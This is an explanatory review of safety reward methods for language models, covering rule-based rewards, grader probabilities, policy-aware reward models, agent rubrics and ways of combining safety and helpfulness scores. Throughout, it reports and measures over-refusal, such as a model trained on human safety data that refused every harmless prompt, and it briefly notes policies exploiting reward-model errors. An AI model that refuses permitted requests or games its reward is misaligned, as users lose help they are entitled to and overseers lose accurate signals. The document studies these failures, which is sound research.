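Annotators who compare responses for safety follow written instructions, and a language model can apply the same instructions to every sampled response. The developer can then change the safety policy by editing the text, without asking people to judge old comparisons again. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, developed at OpenAI partly because of a flaw in the team's own human data. When ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators had favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

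### From a policy to a score

Rule-Based Rewards (RBR) starts from two documents. The *content policy* sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Some categories are acceptable, such as asking the model to classify a hateful text. The *behaviour policy* assigns one of three response types to each category:

- A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
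- A *soft refusal*, used for self-harm, also acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help.
- *Comply* means a full answer.

These policies predate safe completions. Under them, a hard refusal that goes on to offer something useful is not ideal.

Mu and colleagues then broke the policies into 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "contains disallowed content". A *grader*, which is also a language model, reads the prompt, the response and one proposition, and answers yes or no. The software records the probability of "yes" rather than the answer. They chose a model trained only to be helpful as the grader because it labelled disallowed content more precisely. They tuned its instructions by hand on 518 completions they had labelled themselves, the only human safety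 data the method needed.

The propositions also define five classes of response, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the five classes sum to one. Proposition and class probabilities together give 18 to 23 features $\phi_i$, depending on the response type. A weighted sum of these features is added to the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ of a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons:

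$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

To fit the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues generated four completions for each of about 6,700 prompts, with a known ranking. A prompt that calls for a hard refusal might get one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. The weights minimise a *hinge loss*, averaged over all pairs in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$:

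$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the scores apart.

Suppose a user asks how to steal a car. The example below uses invented scores and only two features, the probability $\phi_J$ that a response is judgmental and the probability $\phi_D$ that it contains disallowed content. The last three columns give the total reward for different weights on $\phi_J$ and $\phi_D$.

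| Completion, best first | $R_{\text{rm}}$ | $\phi_J$ | $\phi_D$ | Weights 0, 0 | Weights −1, −2.5 | Weights −2, −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Working instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.25 | −2.5 |

Without the rules, the working instructions score highest and the average loss over the three pairs is 2.07. With weights of −1 and −2.5, the short refusal scores highest, but the instructions still score higher than the judgmental refusal, and the loss is 0.63. Doubling both weights separates the two scores in every pair by at least 1 point and brings the loss to zero. The weights needed depend on the scale of $R_{\text{rm}}$, so a developer who replaces the helpfulness model has to refit them. Refitting takes a few minutes on a laptop and needs only about 300 prompts per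 response type.

The method also depends on choosing the right response type for each prompt, a step that Mu and colleagues automated. Human labels agreed with 96% of the automatic "soft refusal" labels and 90% of the "hard refusal" ones, but with only 85% of the "comply" ones. If a prompt is mislabelled, the reward pushes the model towards the wrong type of response.

### Rules compared with human safety data

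Mu and colleagues used PPO to train three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first used only helpfulness data. The second added human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four completions to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third used rule-based rewards (RBR).

The first attempt with human data produced a model that refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless training prompts had a refusal among their low-rated completions, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues added low-rated refusals by hand and retrained the model. RBR avoids this problem because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

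Members of the research team then judged responses without knowing which model had written them. The prompts included 283 that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse outright. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two human-rated percentages. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, was used to label responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column gives the share labeled safe.

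| Training | Safe | Not over-refusing | F1 | Safe on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| With RBR | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

RBR removed most of the over-refusal that came with the human data, and all three models scored about the same on four general ability tests. F1 gives equal weight to a needless refusal and a harmful answer, but a developer worried mainly about rare, severe harm might still prefer human data, because the RBR model gave unsafe responses on WildChat about four times as often as the model trained on human data. The WildChat results are better evidence than F1 that RBR made the model safer than the helpfulness-only model, because the F1 lead over that model is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

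The automated tests that Mu and colleagues designed are weaker evidence, because they use the same propositions and grader as the training reward. If the grader misses a kind of harm during training, it will probably miss it in testing too. The human ratings and Llama Guard 2 are more independent checks.

The reward does not require PPO. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so the reward should work better with RLOO and GRPO than with a batch-wide baseline.

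### What the ablations show

The ablations used a smaller policy, trained with about 0.5% of the large policy's compute. Their results come from the automated tests and are given in percent, with standard errors of up to about two points. "Ideal refusals" is the share of responses to hard-refusal prompts that had every required element and no unwanted ones.

| Training | Safe | Not over-refusing | Ideal refusals |
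|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| With human safety data | 99.3 | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| Full RBR | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| RBR without the safety warm-up | 95.8 | 88.8 | 61.7 |
| RBR without the helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| Safety warm-up only, no rules in the reward | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| RBR with hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| RBR with hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
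| RBR added to the human-data reward model | 96.2 | 91.7 | 83.5 |

The warm-up is supervised fine-tuning on the ideal synthetic completions. Without it, the model refused more harmless prompts but was no less safe. After the warm-up alone, the model wrote ideal refusals 56.2% of the time, but PPO with only the helpfulness reward reduced that to zero. Reinforcement learning may therefore undo a refusal style learned from demonstrations unless the reward supports that style.

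Dropping the helpfulness score on safety prompts changed little. The rules already include propositions about whether a response is helpful, and other prompts still used the helpfulness model. Fitting the weights matters. With hand-set weights at the smaller scale, the rules were too weak to teach the refusal style. At the larger scale, they taught it fairly well but increased over-refusal. RBR also corrected much of the human-data reward model's caution, but safety fell by three points.

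A larger grader reduced over-refusal but hardly changed safety. Average accuracy on the hand-labelled completions rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed completion above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless prompts, but in only 5% on prompts that call for a hard refusal. Both rates were below 2% with the largest. A weak grader therefore mainly harms helpfulness because it often fails to recognise a good answer. Refusal quality was high with the smallest grader, dropped with the middle sizes and recovered with the largest.

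Raising the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to harmless ones made the model safer but increased over-refusal, as in TARS. Using more safety prompts overall had a similar but milder effect and mostly improved refusal style. Soft refusals were poor at first because there were only a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as harmless ones. Making the numbers roughly equal improved soft refusals without hurting the other safety measures.

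Mu and colleagues also cut the human safety data to 518 completions, the number labelled for RBR. F1 fell from 85.7 with the full human data to 81.5, compared with 94.1 for RBR. The annotators differed from the researchers who labelled the RBR set, so the comparison is only rough.

### Probabilities or yes-or-no verdicts

The grader's probability contains more information than its verdict. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested how much this matters with a simpler reward. They used Jev, a commercial model, to estimate the probability that a response meaningfully helps someone cause harm and the probability that it declines the request. The reward was one minus the probability of harm on harmful prompts, and one minus the probability of refusal on other prompts. A second version replaced the harm probability with a verdict, so the reward on harmful prompts was 1 if the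 probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They used a separate safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to find harmful responses that Jev had confidently judged safe. With the probability reward, such responses became rarer in all 11 runs, and the decrease was significant in seven. They tried the yes-or-no reward only on Llama, where such responses became significantly more common in both runs. The yes-or-no reward gives the full reward to a response with a 45% probability of harm, so making that response clearly safe does not increase its reward.

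When Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score for harmless prompts to the probability reward, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% on Llama. A short list of questions can therefore be an effective reward, but the policy will learn little about harms that the grader misses. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Checking the grades with a stronger model may not help much, because no language model that Lee and colleagues tried caught more than one of ten confident misses that human reviewers found late in training.

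### How much weight each rule should get

RBR fits its weights to rankings of synthetic completions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without any fitting, using the *entropy* of each rule's scores. Entropy measures how widely scores are spread over the possible values. It is zero if a rule always gives the same score and highest if it gives every score equally often. With $p_k(z)$ the share of responses to which rule $k$ gives score $z$, the entropy and weight are

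$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is normally 2. Suppose one rule gives 90% of responses the top score and the rest the bottom score, while another spreads its scores evenly over five values. Their entropies are 0.33 and 1.61, so if these were the only two rules, they would get weights of 0.66 and 0.34.

The idea comes from an observation about ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping by race or gender. Llama3-70B-Instruct scored about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule. Rules whose scores had higher entropy, meaning they were more evenly spread, were worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. Li and colleagues suggest that evenly spread scores are close to random guessing.

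But low entropy doesn't guarantee a useful rule. A rule that gives every response the same score can't rank them, yet it has zero entropy and gets the largest weight. A yes-or-no rule that correctly separated every pair would have the highest entropy possible for two scores. Li and colleagues also prove that a "maximally entropic" rule gets almost no weight when training optimises the weights, but they define such a rule as one that does not score correct responses higher. The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the observed correlation, which might not hold for other rules or graders.

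Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict all ten scores and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench. The single-score model in the table started from the same weights and was trained on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss. "Safe prompts" is the percentage accuracy on pairs where a helpful answer should beat a refusal.

| Reward model | All safety pairs | Safe prompts |
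|---|---|---|
| Single score | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| One rule, chosen at random | 76.4 | 53.6 |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5 | 70.4 |
| Ten rules, weights from a trained network | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 72.4 |

About half of ENCORE's advantage over the single-score model comes from splitting the judgement into rules, and half from the entropy weights. Most of the gain from the entropy weights is in one of the five test categories, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On another base model, ENCORE again beat the single-score model overall (83.1% to 79.3%) but did worse on safe prompts (68.8% to 78.0%). On that base model, scoring by rules with equal weights did worse overall than the single score. ENCORE ranked fixed responses better than the single-score model overall, but Li and colleagues did not use it to train a policy.

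Separate weights also let a developer deliberately adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 scored criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. They fitted weights to AI rankings, then changed some by hand. Giving more weight to fulfilling requests made three models both more helpful and more harmful, so adjusting the weights did not remove the trade-off. They fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring response to each prompt rather than using a policy gradient.

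### Letting a judge read the whole policy

A capable judge can also read the whole policy and give a response one score, without separate propositions. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this approach for o1 and the company's other early reasoning models. Training starts with a helpful model that has seen no safety data. As with Beam, OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning on examples written with the policy in the prompt, after removing the policy from them. A reward model with access to the policy filters these examples and then scores new responses during reinforcement learning.

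A judge of this kind can consider how rules interact and use distinctions that are hard to express as yes-or-no questions. Changing the policy also doesn't require new propositions or weights. But the judge's single score doesn't show which rule a response broke, and Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate at answering narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, than at rating a response against a long policy.

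The judge's verdicts may also depend on the wording of the policy instead of its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a score for testing this. A judge loses points if its verdicts change when someone rewrites the policy without changing its meaning, or if they don't shift in the expected direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient. A developer could run this test before using a judge as a reward.

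OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, and OpenAI does not report a comparison between this reward and one built from propositions. In PolicyAlign, the GRPO baseline's reward model also had access to the policy, but the baseline still increased over-refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so access to the policy alone does not prevent over-refusal.

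### A reward model that takes the policy as input

General language models are not trained to give finely graded safety scores, and most safety classifiers learn one fixed policy. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give finely graded scores under different policies. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, takes a policy, a conversation and a response, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 based on how likely it is to label the response "safe" rather than "unsafe".

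Two kinds of synthetic training data teach CSRM to follow the policy it reads:

- Jiang and colleagues add or remove rules so that the correct label for the same response changes. For example, a new rule may forbid something in a response that was previously acceptable.
- They write stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule and train CSRM to give a response a lower score under the stricter version. They keep a pair of versions only if a statistical test confirms that the stricter one almost always catches what the lenient one catches.

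On CoSApien, a benchmark of unusual policies, CSRM classified responses with an F1 of 0.946, compared with 0.840 for LlamaGuard-3 and 0.814 for the original Llama model. Without the added and removed rules in its training data, CSRM scored 0.815. The strictness pairs mattered more for ranking, raising accuracy on pairs of stricter and more lenient policies from 58% to 76%.

Jiang and colleagues then used REINFORCE++ to train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 separately for each of five policies, none of which CSRM had seen. They generated 1,024 prompts per policy and sampled eight responses to each. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, and only the safety model changed between runs. Each cell gives the trained model's safety score, from 0 to 1, followed by its helpfulness score:

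| Policy | LlamaGuard-3 as reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as reward | CSRM as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.62 / 4.46 | 0.92 / 3.80 | 0.77 / 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.78 / 4.28 | 0.87 / 3.49 | 0.81 / 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.71 / 4.48 | 0.87 / 3.59 | 0.80 / 4.72 |
| Language learning | 0.71 / 4.48 | 0.93 / 3.04 | 0.83 / 4.71 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.84 / 4.53 | 0.94 / 4.12 | 0.85 / 4.89 |

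CSRM beat LlamaGuard-3 on both measures for every policy, although the LlamaGuard-3 results for game development and language learning are identical to three decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error. For example, the publisher's policy forbids any mention of alcohol. When a user asked for a story about teenagers in a bar, the model trained with LlamaGuard-3 wrote them as tipsy, while the one trained with CSRM had them drink juice and mocktails.

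Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, as the judge always gave a safer but much less helpful policy than using CSRM. CSRM had the best combined score, which multiplies safety by helpfulness as the reward does. A company for which any violation is serious might still prefer the general model. Jiang and colleagues also used CSRM in an offline method related to DPO, and the language-learning model scored 0.99 for safety and 3.99 for helpfulness. Training with REINFORCE++ instead made it more helpful but less safe.

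CSRM doesn't follow the written policy perfectly. It flagged 84% of responses that broke exactly one rule when that rule was in the policy. Deleting the rule lowered this by 12.5 points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 71 points. Explicit permission is therefore a more effective way to allow something than deleting the rule against it. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether a model can learn to exploit CSRM over long training.

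### Rules written for each task

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging a response, often written for one specific task. Task-specific rubrics are useful for *agents*, models that act through software tools, because the right precautions depend on the tools and the request. In *RUBAS* (2026), Loye, Su and colleagues trained agents with GRPO on 2,353 tasks, 85% of them harmful. GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for each task, with criteria in up to four areas: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it is helpful. Ordinary code checks most criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. A judge model is used only to decide whether a response is a refusal.

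The reward is a weighted average over the four areas, each scored from −1 to 1. A model that meets criteria carrying three quarters of an area's weight scores 0.5 in that area. Loye and colleagues also subtract 0.6 if the model leaves its reasoning empty, since it might otherwise learn to skip reasoning.

They compared the rubrics with two simpler rewards, also training with GRPO. One used fixed rules about whether the agent refused and which tools it called, and the other used a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from Qwen3Guard. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four agent-safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with rubrics, 24.2% with fixed rules and 26.0% with the verdict. Scores on a test of ordinary tool use were similar for all three, at 79% to 81%, compared with 83.7% before training. On Qwen3-14B, the rubrics' advantage almost disappeared, with risk scores of 24.8%, 26.4% and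 27.7% in the same order. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with either simpler reward destroyed the model's ability to use tools, while the rubrics lowered risk from 37.1% to 28.2%.

Loye and colleagues also removed one area at a time from the reward. Removing the criteria for a safe final response lowered the safety score (100 minus the risk score) by 12.0 points, and removing those for tool choice lowered it by 5.7. Removing the criteria for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered tool-use performance by 3.8, and removing those for helpfulness lowered tool-use performance by 2.1. Letting GPT-5.1 choose the weights for each task was no better than using fixed weights. The criteria seem to matter more than fine adjustments to their weights, at least while no area dominates the reward.

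## Combining a safety score with a helpfulness score

A developer who scores safety and helpfulness separately has to combine the scores into one reward. The simplest ways are to add them, multiply them, or choose between them according to the type of prompt. These methods can favour quite different responses.

### Adding or multiplying the scores

With a safety score $s$, a helpfulness score $h$ and a weight $w$ on safety, the sum and the product are

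$$r_{\text{sum}} = w s + h, \qquad r_{\text{prod}} = s\,h$$

The table applies them to the four responses to the question about how thieves get into locked cars, with $w = 1$.

| Response | $s$ | $h$ | Sum | RLOO advantage, sum | Product | RLOO advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer with working instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.43 |
| B: bare refusal | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
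| C: refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| D: partial answer with a few risky details | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

A reward for safety alone gave B and C the same advantage, 0.47. Both combined rewards make B less likely because it scores below the average of the other three responses (1.2 against 1.3 for the sum, 0.20 against 0.36 for the product). C is as safe as B and more useful, so it raises that average. If the other three responses were all copies of A, B would still get a positive advantage (+0.3 from the sum, +0.2 from the product), so a policy that can only refuse curtly would still learn to refuse.

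However, adding helpfulness to the safety reward changes D's advantage from slightly negative to clearly positive, so the update also reinforces D's risky details.

The sum works here only for a narrow range of weights. If $w$ is below 0.7, the working instructions score higher than the bare refusal. If $w$ is above about 1.2, the bare refusal gets a positive advantage again. The range differs for other prompts, and there may be no single weight that suits them all. Some methods treat safety as a constraint by adjusting the weight during training.

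The product has no weight to tune, but it still rewards partly unsafe answers. D's reward of 0.48 is higher than that of a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4. A developer who wants a stricter reward can raise $s$ to a power. With $s^3 h$, D's reward falls to 0.17 and its advantage to −0.09.

Sums and products differ most when every sampled response is dangerous. Suppose three responses all have $s = 0$ and have helpfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The product is zero for all three, so the policy-gradient term vanishes. The sum, after subtracting the mean, gives advantages of +0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the update reinforces the most helpful dangerous response.

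Multiplying the scores gives a refusal with $h = 0$ the same zero reward as a harmful answer with $s = 0$, so the helpfulness model must give refusals some credit. The product also needs scores with a meaningful zero. Raising every helpfulness score by 1 leaves the advantages unchanged when the two scores are added, but it changes the product from $sh$ to $sh + s$, which includes an extra reward for safety. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer has to map them onto a range such as 0 to 1 first, and the choice of mapping affects the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

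### Switching the reward by type of prompt

The reward can switch between the two scores, as in TARS, using the safety score on harmful prompts and the helpfulness score on harmless ones. This avoids having to weigh one score against the other, but it depends on a correct label for every prompt.

If the car question is labelled "harmful", the reward is safety alone, and the bare refusal gets the same reward as the considerate one. If it is labelled "harmless", the reward is $h$, and the RLOO advantages of A to D are 0.37, −0.57, −0.03 and 0.23. The update then favours working instructions and discourages both refusals. Labelling a harmless question "harmful" is a milder mistake, but it causes over-refusal. For example, a stock refusal to "How can I kill a Python process?" would get the maximum reward. Such mistakes are hard to avoid with dual-use questions, since neither label really fits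 them.

Chen and colleagues use a switch that limits the damage. Their reward model scores safety $r_s$, utility and honesty, with $\bar r$ the mean of the three:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_s & \text{harmful prompt} \\ \min(r_s, \bar r) & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

A response in the wrong format gets zero. On harmless prompts, taking the minimum means that an answer scores well only if it is both safe and helpful. If the car question were wrongly labelled "harmless", its four responses would get 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 with honesty left out, so the working instructions would still come last. The minimum can't help when a harmless prompt is labelled "harmful".

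In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, removing this switch raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 7.8%. Removing only the KL penalty on harmless prompts raised it to 6.6%, and removing both raised it to 14.4%. The switch's effect on harmful responses is less clear because the reported figures conflict. When over-refusal is 14.4%, the average safety error over four benchmarks that include it can't be below 3.6%, but the reported average is 2.36%.

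A switch also works better with the per-prompt baselines of RLOO and GRPO than with a batch-wide baseline, which would compare safety scores with helpfulness scores. If safety scores average 0.95 and helpfulness scores average 0.6, nearly every answer to a harmless prompt falls below the batch mean, whether it is good or bad.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI's safe-completion training, from 2025, multiplies the safety score by the helpfulness score. Yuan and colleagues describe two reward models that take the prompt and the final response as input, but not the reasoning. The safety model gives $s = 1$ to a response that fully follows the written policy and $s = 0$ to one with a severe or definite violation. Borderline, low-severity violations get values in between.

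The helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, covers two kinds of help. *Direct helpfulness* is how well the response does what the user asked. *Indirect helpfulness* is how well it supports the user's underlying goals and well-being in other ways, such as by clearly explaining a refusal and offering constructive alternatives. A response that does well on either kind gets a high score.

When the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score, a refusal needs some helpfulness score to be rewarded, and counting indirect helpfulness provides it. If a direct answer would break the safety policy, its reward falls towards zero. The model can then get a higher reward by refusing in an indirectly helpful way, though a bare refusal still gets little.

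OpenAI also changed the supervised stage. As in deliberative alignment, a model with the safety policy in its prompt writes the example answers. But OpenAI now instructs it to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that redirects the user, rather than between complying and refusing.

The written policy on illicit behaviour also changed. The old criterion was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one is whether the response would meaningfully lower the barrier to harm, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance, helping with troubleshooting or disclosing sensitive data. Intent still matters if a user says they want to blow up a building, in which case the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

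The main test compares the *controlled pair*, the two models that differ only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues trained both in a set-up like o4-mini's, an OpenAI reasoning model. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which response. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same way. "More helpful" is the share of comparisons that each model won, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

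| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Safe-completion training produced a large gain in helpfulness and a small but statistically significant gain in safety. The safety gain was greater for the worst responses. In the controlled pair, the training cut by a third the share of responses that people rated clearly unsafe. GPT-5's share of clearly unsafe responses was half of o3's.

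A larger test used automated graders and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. On openly malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe responses by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Safety on malicious requests for illicit help fell slightly, although the unsafe responses tended to be less severe. GPT-5's safety score was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

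Biology is a hard case for refusal training because most dangerous questions also have legitimate uses. Yuan and colleagues used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that looked risky. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point. GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measures. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

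The controlled pair is good evidence for the whole training method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The demonstrations changed along with the reward, and the policy may have too. A weighted sum might have worked as well with the same demonstrations and the same credit for indirect help. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is even weaker evidence, because those models differ in many ways besides safety training.

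OpenAI applied safe-completion training to all its GPT-5 models and still tests its late-2026 models for the same behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions, with separate parts for users under 18 and for agents, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same parts for GPT-6.1 Terra. The behaviour is therefore still a goal, but this doesn't establish that the reward is still a product of two scores.

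### A reward model with four scores

Some developers add more than two scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained a small reward model to rate politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each from 0 to 1. They added the four with equal weights and used GRPO with four responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The prompts were about 6,000 attempts to elicit bad behaviour, with 1,000 more for testing. Each cell shows the average score before and after training:

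| Model | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

Every score rose at every size, and safety rose most. But the policy was trained against the same reward model that produced these scores, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the reward model's errors. A small human evaluation suggests that the 7B model did improve. Three annotators compared its responses to 100 prompts before and after training, and they preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

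Equal weights are risky on harmful prompts because three of the four scores can favour a harmful answer. A polite, clear and practical set of harmful instructions could score 0.9 on those three and 0 for safety, averaging 0.68. A bare refusal that scored 0.9 for politeness, 0.5 for meaningfulness, 0.2 for actionability and 1 for safety would average 0.65. The reward doesn't rule out such cases, but they can't have dominated, because training still made these models safer.

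Li and colleagues also trained the 0.5B model with a reward model that predicted the combined score directly. Safety rose slightly further, to 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the model refused more than necessary. They conclude that separate scores keep one goal from dominating, but this doesn't follow, because both reward models predicted the same equally weighted total. The separate scores may have made the prediction more accurate, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

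An example from Li and colleagues shows how much depends on the definition of "safe". A user playing a secret agent asked how to get past facial recognition. The original 7B model named some well-known methods in general terms, while the trained model declined and offered to discuss security principles. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement, but OpenAI's safe-completion policy might have allowed the original answer, since it permits broad overviews of how car thieves work. Li and colleagues did not test harmless prompts separately, so they could have missed over-refusal.

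### When different scores get the same advantage

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which causes trouble when the reward is a sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two yes-or-no rewards and two responses per prompt. Suppose the rewards are for safety and helpfulness. If one response earns neither and the other earns only one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better response earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The second difference is twice as large, but GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. (With $K$ instead of $K-1$ in the standard deviation, they would be −1 and 1.)

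RLOO would give −1 and 1 in one case and −2 and 2 in the other, so removing the division solves this example. With more responses per prompt, however, Liu and colleagues found that many combinations of scores still share an advantage. Their method, *group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization* (GDPO), normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,K})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,K})}$$

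Here $r_{k,i}$ is response $i$'s score on reward $k$. GDPO then normalises the result over the whole batch, so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. Before that last step, the response that earns both rewards gets 1.41 and the one that earns only one gets 0.71.

GDPO doesn't distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Each response's total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. They write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel if their weights are equal. The same happens when some responses are safe but useless and the rest are useful but unsafe.

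Separate normalisation also changes the balance between the scores. In the car example, the standard deviation is 0.41 for safety and 0.27 for helpfulness. Dividing by these reduces the weight on safety, relative to helpfulness, from 1 to about 0.66, which is below the 0.7 needed to keep working instructions from scoring higher than a bare refusal. Before batch normalisation, the GDPO advantages of A to D are −0.56, −0.73, 0.76 and 0.53, so the update discourages the bare refusal more than the dangerous answer.

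Like GRPO, GDPO magnifies classifier noise. With four acceptable responses that score 0.98, 1, 1 and 0.992 for safety, the advantages are the same as before. The most helpful response gets −0.56 even though it is now acceptable, whereas RLOO on the plain sum would give it +0.35. A developer using GDPO for safety should probably round off such small differences first.

### What tests of GDPO found

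Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code. In mathematics and code, the model also earned a reward for keeping its response under 4,000 tokens. The table gives some of their results in percent:

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
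| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | over the length limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Codeforces, DeepSeek-R1-7B | tests passed | 46.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| Codeforces, DeepSeek-R1-7B | over the length limit | 82.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

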